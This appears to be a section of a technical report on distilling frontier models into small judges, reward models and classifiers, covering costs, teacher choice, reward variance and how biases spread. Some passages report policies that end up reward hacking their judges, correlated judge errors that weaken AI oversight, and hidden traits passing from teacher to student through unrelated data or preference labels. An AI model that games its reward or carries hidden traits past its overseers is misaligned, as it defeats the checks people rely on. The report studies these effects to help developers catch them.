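A developer who trains a small judge pays for the teacher's labels and the training at the start, then saves money on every later judgement. The number of judgements needed to recover the initial cost is:

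Break-even number = (cost of labels + cost of training and testing) / (teacher's cost per judgement − small judge's cost per judgement)

Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for 3,766 GPT-4o labels, or $0.00065 per judgement. Suppose that a GPU costs $2 an hour, and that the probe takes an hour to train and uses one GPU to judge. Each of the probe's judgements then costs about $0.00002, which is $0.00063 less than one from GPT-4o. The labels and training cost about $4.43 together, so the probe breaks even after about 7,000 judgements.

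The training run needed about 190,000 judgements. GPT-4o would have cost about $124 for the whole run, and the probe about $9, including its labels and training. The probe would have paid for itself in the first 4% of the run, and the developer could reuse it for other runs on similar questions.

A more expensive teacher hardly changes the break-even number, because it raises both the cost of the labels and the saving. If GPT-4o cost ten times as much, the break-even number would fall to about 4,100, close to the number of labels collected. But the saving over the whole run would be about ten times as large, so a small judge is most worth training when the teacher is expensive.

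Human testing can cost far more than the labels. A test set of 1,600 human judgements at $1 each, the low end of Lambert's estimate, would raise the break-even number to about 2.5 million, or roughly one pass through the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues with 16 answers to each. Only the additional testing for the small judge belongs in the formula, because a developer who uses the teacher directly also has to check it against people.

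Small models also save money in data selection. At the Gemini Flash rate in *LittleLearner*, labelling 1% of FineWeb-Edu would cost about $460,000. A classifier trained on those labels, if it were as fast as the original FineWeb-Edu classifier, would take about 520 H100 hours to process the whole collection, or about $1,600 at $3 an hour. The total is about a hundredth of the $46 million it would cost to have Gemini Flash label every page. Nearly all of it is for Gemini Flash's labels, so the best way to reduce it further is to find out how small a sample is enough to train the classifier.

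A small judge that reasons at length may never save as much compute as its training used. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning their reasoning judges took 160 to 240 GPU hours, and the reinforcement learning that followed took another 640 to 1,280. Running the judge for one policy took 3,840. Even if the teacher's labels took no GPU time to produce, the small judge would make up for its training in a single run only if running the teacher instead took 21% to 40% more GPU time.

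It is uncertain whether the small judges save computation compared with their teacher, gpt-oss-120b, because the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. An 8-billion-parameter judge that writes equally long reasoning could need more arithmetic than the teacher, although it takes up less memory. The score-only judges took 80 to 160 GPU hours to train and generated almost no text, but every policy trained with one ended up severely reward hacking.

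### Which savings are exact

Of the small models in this section, only the draft model saves time without adding error, provided the software calculates the update from the policy's own probabilities, not the draft model's. Apart from rounding differences, the policy's answers follow the same probabilities as they would without a draft model. A bad draft model makes generation slower, which a developer can see by timing it. Overlapping the stages can add error, because some answers then come from an older version of the policy than the one being updated.

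Developers who use data classifiers and small judges save time in exchange for some wrong labels. With a classifier, they can often choose which kind of mistake is more common. *LittleLearner* set its filters strictly enough to exclude nearly all text above primary-school level, but in two tests the filters also discarded 58% to 65% of the suitable documents. Losing that much is reasonable when there is plenty of text. The text doesn't change in response to the classifier, so the error rate on similar text should stay about the same.

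In the run by Xie and colleagues, replacing the generative judge with the probe saved more than 22 hours of judging time. A developer could use some of the time saved this way for outside checks of the policy's answers, because a small judge's error rate can rise during training as the policy learns to exploit its mistakes.

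## When a better top model improves the other models

When a stronger frontier model becomes available, a developer can use it to retrain its smaller models. The strongest claim about this is that every smaller model gets better, the improved models help train a better frontier model, and the gains accumulate with each round.

### Dean's case for building the largest model

Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, helped develop distillation with Geoffrey Hinton and Oriol Vinyals. In a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, he said Google doesn't have to choose between frontier models and small ones, because "you have to have the frontier model in order to then distill it". He said a small model that learns from the larger model's probabilities can benefit from many passes over a very large training set and come very close to the largest model's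 performance.

This argument is narrower than the strong claim. It implies that a good small model requires a frontier model, but a better frontier model might not produce a better small one, for instance if the small model lacks the capacity to learn more. Dean was also talking about general-purpose models such as Gemini Flash, Google's line of fast, cheap models. A judge needs one particular skill, and a test of general ability doesn't show whether the judge has learned that skill.

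Dean also pointed out that people ask for harder things as models improve. A year earlier, Google's models could do only his simpler coding tasks, and he now gives them much more complicated ones. Judging probably gets harder too, because the answers being scored come from ever stronger models.

### How much of an improvement gets through

The strong claim holds only if a better teacher gives better labels, those labels produce a better judge, that judge produces a better policy, and that policy becomes the next teacher or helps build it. Some of the improvement can be lost at each step.

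Suppose a teacher labels answers as good or bad, and its student disagrees with it on a fraction d of them, whether or not the teacher is right. The student is correct when it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one. If t is the teacher's accuracy, then:

Student's accuracy = t × (1 − d) + (1 − t) × d

If the student disagrees with its teacher on 12% of labels, raising the teacher's accuracy from 80% to 90% raises the student's by 7.6 percentage points, from 72.8% to 80.4%.

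| Student disagrees with teacher on | Student's accuracy, 80% teacher | Student's accuracy, 90% teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of labels | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| 6% | 76.4% | 85.2% | 8.8 |
| 12% | 72.8% | 80.4% | 7.6 |
| 20% | 68.0% | 74.0% | 6.0 |
| 30% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 4.0 |

The student gets 1 − 2d of the gain, where d is how often it disagrees with the model it learned from. When d is 12%, the student gets 76%. A second model that learned from the student and disagreed with it equally often would get only 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%, of the original gain.

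The calculation assumes that the student copies the new teacher as well as it copied the old one, but the capacity gap may prevent this. If the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher rose from 12% to 21.5%, its accuracy would be 72.8%, the same as with the old teacher.

Real disagreements are also not independent of the teacher's mistakes. A student that learns from many labels can average out its teacher's random mistakes and become more accurate than the teacher, but if the mistakes follow a pattern, the student tends to learn it.

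Suppose the student judge is used to train a policy, giving a reward of 1 to answers it considers good and 0 to the rest, and is equally accurate on good and bad answers. If its accuracy is a, good answers receive 2a − 1 more reward than bad ones on average. The difference is 0.46 for the judge with 72.8% accuracy and 0.61 for the one with 80.4%, an increase of a third. However, a judge with fewer errors overall can still be the worse reward if its errors are easier for the policy to exploit.

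### What Google reports about Gemini

Dean told Latent Space that for several generations, Google had made each new Flash model as good as the previous generation's larger Pro model, or even substantially better. Google's Gemini leaders made the same point in May 2026, when the company launched Gemini 3.5 Flash. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a speaker identified as Vinyals says he did not expect the pattern to last, but that it seems to be accelerating. He says the team once distilled an ensemble of 50 models into one, and now uses one excellent teacher and one student, with modest changes to the original recipe.

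These statements confirm that Google distils larger models into Flash, but they don't show how much of each improvement comes from a better teacher. Google also improves its training methods between generations, and the same speaker suggests that the first round left plenty of room to do so. To isolate the teacher's effect, Google would have to train the same Flash model twice, once with the old Pro as teacher and once with the new one. Neither interview describes such a test.

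Flash has also improved without a newly released Pro model. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google released the four models between May and early September 2026. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but had not released it by 3 September. On a test of coding agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of runs. Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task, compared with $11.84 for Opus.

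This doesn't refute Dean's argument, because he said that Google doesn't intend to release some of its internal models. One of these could have taught the new Flash models, but that is an inference, and Shao describes other possible causes. Google had moved researchers and computing resources into coding since the start of the year. Flash takes less computation to modify than Pro, so several teams can test changes in parallel. Google also says that long-running loops of AI agents evaluated and refined the models behind Gemini 3.8.

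Part of the improvement may come from the model doing more work on each task. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote about 30% more output per task than its predecessor at the same effort setting, and cost about 40% more per task at the same token prices.

A larger model is only useful as a teacher if it can do something that the student can't. According to Shao, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google discarded some candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they weren't enough of an improvement over Flash. If so, Flash had nearly caught up with the models that would normally have been its next teachers.

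### When the stronger model is the worse teacher

Even a clearly stronger model can be a worse teacher. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested this while building a public dataset for training reasoning models. They had three teachers answer the same questions and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples from each. These were the students' average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science:

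| Teacher | Student trained on programming questions | Student trained on mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though DeepSeek-R1 beat it by 9% on a programming benchmark, 8% on difficult science questions and 23% on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. This may be because QwQ-32B and the student both come from Alibaba's Qwen team, which could make QwQ-32B's text easier for the student to imitate. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effects of other differences between the teachers.

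The best teacher also depended on the skill. When trained on mathematics questions, QwQ-32B's student scored 71.6 on the mathematics benchmarks and DeepSeek-R1's scored 64.8. On the programming benchmarks, the same students scored 10.9 and 14.9, respectively.

The choice of questions mattered more than the choice between these two teachers. Average scores differed by 17.2 points between the best and worst sources of programming questions, and by 1.9 points between QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Guha and colleagues also tried several ways of discarding bad answers, but none improved the student significantly. Having more correct answers in the training data seems to matter less in this setting than one might expect.

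This may not apply to judges. A student learning to reason can benefit from a well-reasoned attempt that ends in the wrong answer, but a judge trained on a wrong verdict learns to make the same mistake. The best evidence on judging is Zhou and colleagues' comparison, in which Qwen3-14B taught a reward model about as well as GPT-4o did, but Qwen3-14B was also a slightly better judge than GPT-4o.

Several of the same researchers have since studied agents, which carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 experiments on how to choose training data for agents. One of their main findings is again that the model with the best benchmark results is not necessarily the best teacher. Keeping the attempts in which the teacher took more turns also produced better students. Changing the source of the tasks changed scores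 by up to 30 percentage points on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair.

Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) takes a similar view of teachers in general. He says the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model, and that the leading open projects have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models. His examples include OpenThoughts, so his evidence is partly the same. He also thinks distillation is becoming less important, because fine-tuning on a teacher's text used to provide most of the improvement after the first stage of training, but reinforcement learning now provides a larger share.

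That argument applies to general-purpose models that learn from a teacher's text. More reinforcement learning means more answers to score, which could make judges and reward models derived from a frontier model more important. Lambert himself notes that post-training increasingly depends on multi-teacher on-policy distillation, although the specialist teachers in that method are usually no larger than the student.

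He still expects a frontier teacher to help when a developer moves into a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A developer elsewhere could start by fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers to similar problems.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A better teacher may produce a reward model that is more accurate but trains the policy more slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this by distinguishing a reward model's accuracy from its reward variance. Accuracy is how often the model puts two answers in the right order, and reward variance is how widely its scores spread over the answers the policy is likely to write.

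Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four answers. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. Both rank the answers in the same order, so they are equally accurate. But the first model's scores have a variance of 0.08, while the second's have a variance of 0.0002, which is 400 times smaller. The second model may still use its full range of scores on answers that the policy rarely writes, so rescaling its scores wouldn't necessarily help.

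With a small variance, the average reward hardly changes when the policy makes one likely answer a little more probable and another a little less so. Training therefore has only a weak signal to follow. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to:

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the example, the second reward model's minimum time is about 7.4 (the cube root of 400) times the first's. The formula doesn't include accuracy.

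They then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained other reward models on the high-quality model's choices between pairs of answers. Some pairs came from the policy and the rest from an existing dataset. They also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave answers very similar scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
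|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The stand-in for human preferences | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

True quality rose much more slowly with the reward model that ranked answers perfectly than with less accurate ones. In the first few passes through the training data, training on an imperfect reward model could even work better than training directly on the stand-in for human preferences. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers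 designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

A reward model's accuracy matters more the longer training lasts. With an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall because of reward hacking. Accuracy also matters more when a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several answers. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice here, because only the order of the scores matters.

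The best reward model also depends on the policy. Of four public reward models used to train several policies, none was best for every policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score gave the most widely spread rewards, and policies trained with it increased their reward the most. But because it was inaccurate, those policies did not improve the most in true quality.

Their main experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which would cancel the difference between the two reward models in the four-answer example. The problem may therefore be smaller with GRPO, but it doesn't disappear. Xie and colleagues suspected that their larger probes trained worse policies under GRPO because the probes gave many answers nearly the same score.

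A developer with a new teacher should therefore have it label the current policy's own answers. In the experiment, this doubled the reward variance compared with using only an existing dataset, and it improved accuracy on the policy's answers.

### Why the gains arrive late

When a developer releases a better frontier model, a judge trained on the old model's labels stays the same until the developer collects new labels, retrains the judge and checks the result.

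The new labels can be cheap, as they were for the probe that Xie and colleagues trained, or very expensive, as they would be for a web-text filter. A new data filter also has no effect until the developer starts another long training run on the filtered text.

Old labels don't help much when the aim is to learn from a new teacher, and some systems don't save a teacher's answers for reuse at all. *Gemini Distillation Service*, from Google Cloud's documentation, describes a product that trains a small Gemini model on a larger one's answers. Each job both samples the teacher and trains the student, so the teacher has to answer the same prompts again if a customer wants to repeat the training.

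The strongest model may not be the best teacher, so the developer also has to test it against other models. Raoof and colleagues used 160 GPU hours to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 examples. Comparing five teachers this way would take 800 GPU hours, plus the time needed to generate the examples.

When a better frontier model improves the judges and reward models, the developer has to recalibrate its evaluations. A cut-off that selected good answers under the old reward model may select too many or too few under the new one. Measuring a new judge by its agreement with the old reference judge can also be misleading. Suppose the old judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the new one on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 74% of questions (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). An evaluator who treats the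 old judge as the standard would conclude that the new one is wrong on 26% of questions, when it is wrong on 10%.

The evaluator can avoid this by testing both judges against the same human labels. To compare a new policy with earlier ones, the evaluator also has to rescore the earlier policies' answers with the new judge. Singh and colleagues found that judges become less accurate on newer models' answers, so some of the benefit of this work is only in restoring lost accuracy.

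These delays matter more when new frontier models arrive often. If a developer has a new one every four months and takes six weeks to rebuild its tools, the tools are a generation behind about a third of the time.

### The loop back to the next frontier model

The gains build on themselves only if the improved tools speed up work on the next frontier model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI's contribution to AI research would make progress accelerate without more researchers or computing power. They study all the ways AI helps research, so distillation is only part of what they measure.

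Their condition is that the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

Return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of research results on capability > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. They estimate the condition as follows:

1. The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency (how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level) with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
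2. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5 for the effect of research results on capability, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. The effect of capability on research must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

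For a rough estimate of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold increase over 16 points compounds to about 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true effect is probably lower still.

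Multiplying the three estimates gives about 0.56. In simplified terms, an extra index point now would lead to another 0.56 points through better research, then 0.32, and so on. The total, including the first point, would be about 2.3 points, so the feedback would be valuable but would die out. At 15%, each point would lead to another full point, and the process would sustain itself.

The estimate is very uncertain, and the effect appears to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

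Better derived models would probably contribute less than the total, because they improve only some parts of development. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which two processes are both necessary and their computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency A follows from:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two processes use the same amount of resources at first and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the two together become 1.8 times as efficient. However much AI improves that one process, overall efficiency can never more than double. Growth therefore speeds up only temporarily unless AI also starts to improve the other process. Amdahl's law limits the benefit of a faster judge in the same way.

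Data is one area where derived models could matter a great deal. The paper cites researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, including better filters and training examples. It suggests that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time improvement, whereas AI might keep producing better data for post-training.

Cunningham and colleagues also think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks with easily checked results, such as mathematics and programming. Judges are most needed for work that is hard to check, where it is also hardest to tell whether a new judge is better than the old one. The part of the loop that runs through judges may therefore be weakest for that work.

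*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models this feedback, comparing its strength with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. It proposes measuring, among other things, how well improvements carry over into successor systems and how long each development cycle takes. Both matter for derived models, since a student that copies its teacher poorly loses part of an improvement, and a slow rebuild delays the rest. The paper also warns that rapid progress does not prove there is a self-amplifying loop, because it can have other causes.

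### Developers who do not own the teacher

Google can distil from any of its own models, but most developers can use only what a model's owner makes available. Google Cloud offers one official route, in which the customer supplies only prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro generates up to five answers to each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is trained on those answers and on Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal reasoning.

Google gives only approved projects access to the service, initially for 30 days. A training set can contain at most 50,000 examples, which must be text only, without calls to outside tools. The student model has to be Gemini 2.5 Flash. A customer could therefore train a judge that writes out its verdicts, but not a 1.7-billion-parameter probe like the one Xie and colleagues built.

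Other developers collect a model's answers without such a service. Lambert says fine-tuning sets contain on the order of a million prompts, about 20 times the limit of Google's service. He says some developers get around the intended use of a company's interface to obtain a model's reasoning along with its final answers, because the answers alone would be very hard to train on. He thinks this kind of training explains why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

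According to Lambert, Anthropic has said that DeepSeek and others used its models as judges in a data pipeline for reinforcement learning. He doubts that this had much effect. The number of samples was very small, he says, and the developers probably used them to start off an internal model or run a small experiment. He also argues that Chinese laboratories could not afford to use the strongest models this way, and that the gain would be limited because graders in reinforcement learning are unreliable.

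The argument about cost depends on how much the judge has to read. At five cents per short judgement, scoring each of the roughly 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1's main run once would cost about $265,000, which a large company could afford. If each judgement meant reading a long record of an agent's work and cost $1, the same number of judgements would cost $5.3 million. A developer could also buy a few thousand judgements to train its own small judge, as Xie and colleagues did, so a small number of samples doesn't prove that the effect was small.

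Lambert's argument about timing is stronger. He says two leading Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, came out too soon after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for it to have contributed much to their training, although it could help train their successors.

He also suggests that models with public weights may be easier to distil from, because developers can modify and experiment with them. Public weights also give a student model access to the teacher's probabilities, which on-policy distillation needs. A developer without access to the strongest closed model may therefore lose less than one would expect from the gap in benchmark scores, particularly if an open model already judges the task well.

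## How a top model's errors and biases spread

A frontier model's mistakes reach its derived models by the same routes as its improvements. If one model is used to label the training data, train the reward model and judge the finished policy, a single bias can enter at all three points, and none of the automatic checks will detect it. How far an error spreads depends largely on whether it is random or follows a pattern.

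### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a teacher compares pairs of answers and picks the better one 80% of the time, making its mistakes at random. A reward model that learns from many of these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss will score the better answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The mistakes shrink the difference between the scores but don't reverse it. With 100 labels, the share of correct ones could easily range from 72% to 88%. With 10,000, it will almost always be within one percentage point of 80%, so collecting more data averages the mistakes out.

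If the teacher model picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for the longer answer. This preference is hard to tell from chance in 100 labels, but in 10,000 it is clear, and the reward model learns it precisely. More data from the same teacher therefore makes this kind of error more likely to pass to the reward model.

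The preference for length could then affect a whole project:

1. The teacher selects training examples from pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short. It picks the long one 60% of the time, so a policy fine-tuned on its selection writes long answers about 60% of the time.
2. The reward model adds its bonus of 0.41 to long answers. Suppose reinforcement learning raises their share to 90%.
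3. The teacher compares the new policy with the original model, which writes long answers half the time. In 45% of comparisons only the new policy's answer is long, in 5% only the original's is, and in the rest the lengths match. The new policy wins 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 54%, of the comparisons.

The answers are no better than before, and a judge with no length bias would have given a win rate of 50%. With 2,000 comparisons, 54% would look like a statistically significant improvement.

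### Preference leakage

In the third step, the judge is also the model that chose the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of relationship inflates scores in *Preference Leakage*. They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of the smaller student models Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. Two students with different teachers then answered the questions in two public benchmarks, and both teachers judged which student did better.

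The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates from both teachers. If a student gets a 60% win rate from its own teacher and 40% from the other, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The researchers then average the two students' scores.

They varied the relation between the model that generated the data and the model that judged the results, using Mistral-7B students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families:

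| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) | 2.8% |

In an evenly balanced case, a score of 23.6% means a student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. The second and third rows are the most relevant to derived models. In those tests, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student, and the extra step removed little of the bias. The score in the last row may be low partly because the older judges are weaker, since a less consistent judge also has less consistent preferences.

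The effect did not appear when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two teachers, where the scores were −0.1% and 1.7%. This doesn't prove that those judges were fair, because the score measures only differences between two judges. If both were biased towards the same style, each would favour the other's student as much as its own.

Leakage also depended heavily on the training method. Students that were fine-tuned on human-written text and then learned a teacher's preferences through DPO had a leakage score of only 5.2%, which is encouraging for developers who use a frontier model only to label answers. Leakage grew with the share of training data from the related model, with no safe threshold, and was highest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up frequent features, such as formatting.

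Preference leakage differs from self-preference, in which a judge favours text it wrote itself. Earlier research linked self-preference to a judge's ability to recognise its own writing. In the leakage experiments, the judges were mostly no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, with accuracies from 30% to 53%. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82% of the time. The students' text therefore carried traces of its origin, which could influence a judge even if it couldn't identify the author. A developer can prevent self-preference by not letting a model judge its own answers, but this doesn't stop the model from favouring its students' answers.

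Rewriting the answers in a more neutral style before judging reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to explain about half of the leakage. Most of these experiments used models from 2024, and the effect could well be larger or smaller for current ones.

### When two judges make the same mistakes

Models that aren't directly related can also make similar mistakes, for instance because they learned from much of the same web text. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), language models judged dozens of others from several families. The paper argues that a model is less effective at checking another when the two make similar mistakes.

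The cost is easy to calculate. If two judges each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

Probability that both err = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two judges each err on 10% of items and their errors are independent, the probability that both err on the same item is 0.01. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that probability rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.055.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
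|---|---|---|
| Both judges wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Judges agree on a yes-or-no verdict | 82% | 91% |
| Agreed verdicts that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% |

The correlated judges agree more often, which makes them look more reliable, but the verdicts they agree on are wrong five times as often. A developer who keeps only training examples that both judges accept would therefore let through many more bad ones than they would expect from the judges' individual error rates.

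Measuring the correlation requires a set of answers with trusted labels. In 1,000 such answers, two independent judges would both be wrong on about 10, and the two correlated judges would both be wrong on about 55, a difference too large to be due to chance.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, someone could in principle find the bias by reading the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect called subliminal learning, which they later described in *Nature*. A teacher with some trait generates data that has no apparent connection to the trait, and a student trained on that data still acquires the trait.

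Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, closely followed the original design:

1. The teacher's instructions tell it that it loves a certain animal, and the researchers ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without seeing the instructions about the animal.
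4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model served as both teacher and student, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% in the best run with the model's standard instructions.

The original explanation depends on teacher and student having the same starting weights. Suppose a small change δ to those weights gave the teacher its trait. The change also slightly alters the numbers it writes, by about Jδ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. If a student with the same starting weights takes a small training step of size η to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then:

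δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η × |Jδ|²

This can't be negative, so copying the numbers moves the student at least partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that the teacher and student need the same starting weights, because otherwise the student can't connect the pattern in the numbers to the same trait.

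Newer experiments show that shared weights help a lot but aren't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number sequences, mostly using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The controls had learned from numbers written by a teacher without the preference.

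| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

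The last column includes only students that beat every control, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller than the column shows. The strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the student had become worse at language in general.

On-policy distillation carried traits between models more consistently. The student continued ordinary web text, the researchers removed any passage that mentioned the animal, and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Much of this signal is easier to explain than the signal in the numbers, because the teacher can give "bear" a raised probability even where the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten likeliest tokens and excluded animal names from the calculation, transfer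 fell sharply. A developer who filters the text but trains on the teacher's probabilities therefore filters only part of what the student learns from.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but not when they trained the whole model. Their best wolf result also fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they tested the student without its standard instructions. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained every weight, though in a much smaller model.

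The effect extends beyond favourite animals to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters passed some of that skill, through its answers to unrelated requests, to a student copied from the same original model. The student remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait sometimes increases more in the student than the teacher's own trait does, so a developer who tests only for the teacher's known bias could miss the change.

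A more practical test found no hidden transfer. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open models on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is closer to how developers use a teacher than training on number sequences is. The teacher's answers were 45 points more censored on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched control questions. The students became better at finance and were no more censored than the original American model. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that sells models for finance, and they tested only one subject and one kind of bias.

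### Hidden traits in verdicts and scores

A judge's verdicts contain far less information than pages of text, but they can still pass on a hidden trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one bit per comparison. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the same model, told to love a certain animal, only picked one sequence as preferred and one as rejected. After DPO on these choices, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control's on the paper's scale. When the researchers reversed the labels, it was 7.9 points lower.

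The result varied by animal, and the labels were unlike those of an ordinary judge. The software chose the sequence whose probability rose most when the judge was told to love cats, which cancels out nearly everything that affects the judge's choice other than the trait.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed this artificial help. They trained students of 1 to 2 billion parameters with GRPO, using one judge's full score as the reward. The students wrote only numbers or invented words. They ran each experiment with two judges that preferred different animals, and measured whether the students' preferences moved apart in the expected direction. They found clear evidence of this in 17 of 48 settings. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

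The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several of the 17 settings, the students' actual answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They also tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and in some settings these tendencies spread to the students' answers. Because the judge's score was the probability it gave to the text, these experiments don't show how often an ordinary verdict on quality would have the same effect.

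This evidence is reason for some caution, but not alarm, about training a judge on a teacher's short verdicts. Short labels don't rule out hidden transfer, particularly if the teacher, the judge and the policy all come from the same base model. But none of the experiments followed a trait from a teacher's verdicts into a small trained judge and then into a policy, and each step would probably weaken the trait. A visible bias, such as a preference for longer answers, is stronger and better documented, so a developer with limited time should look for that first.

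### Capability without safeguards

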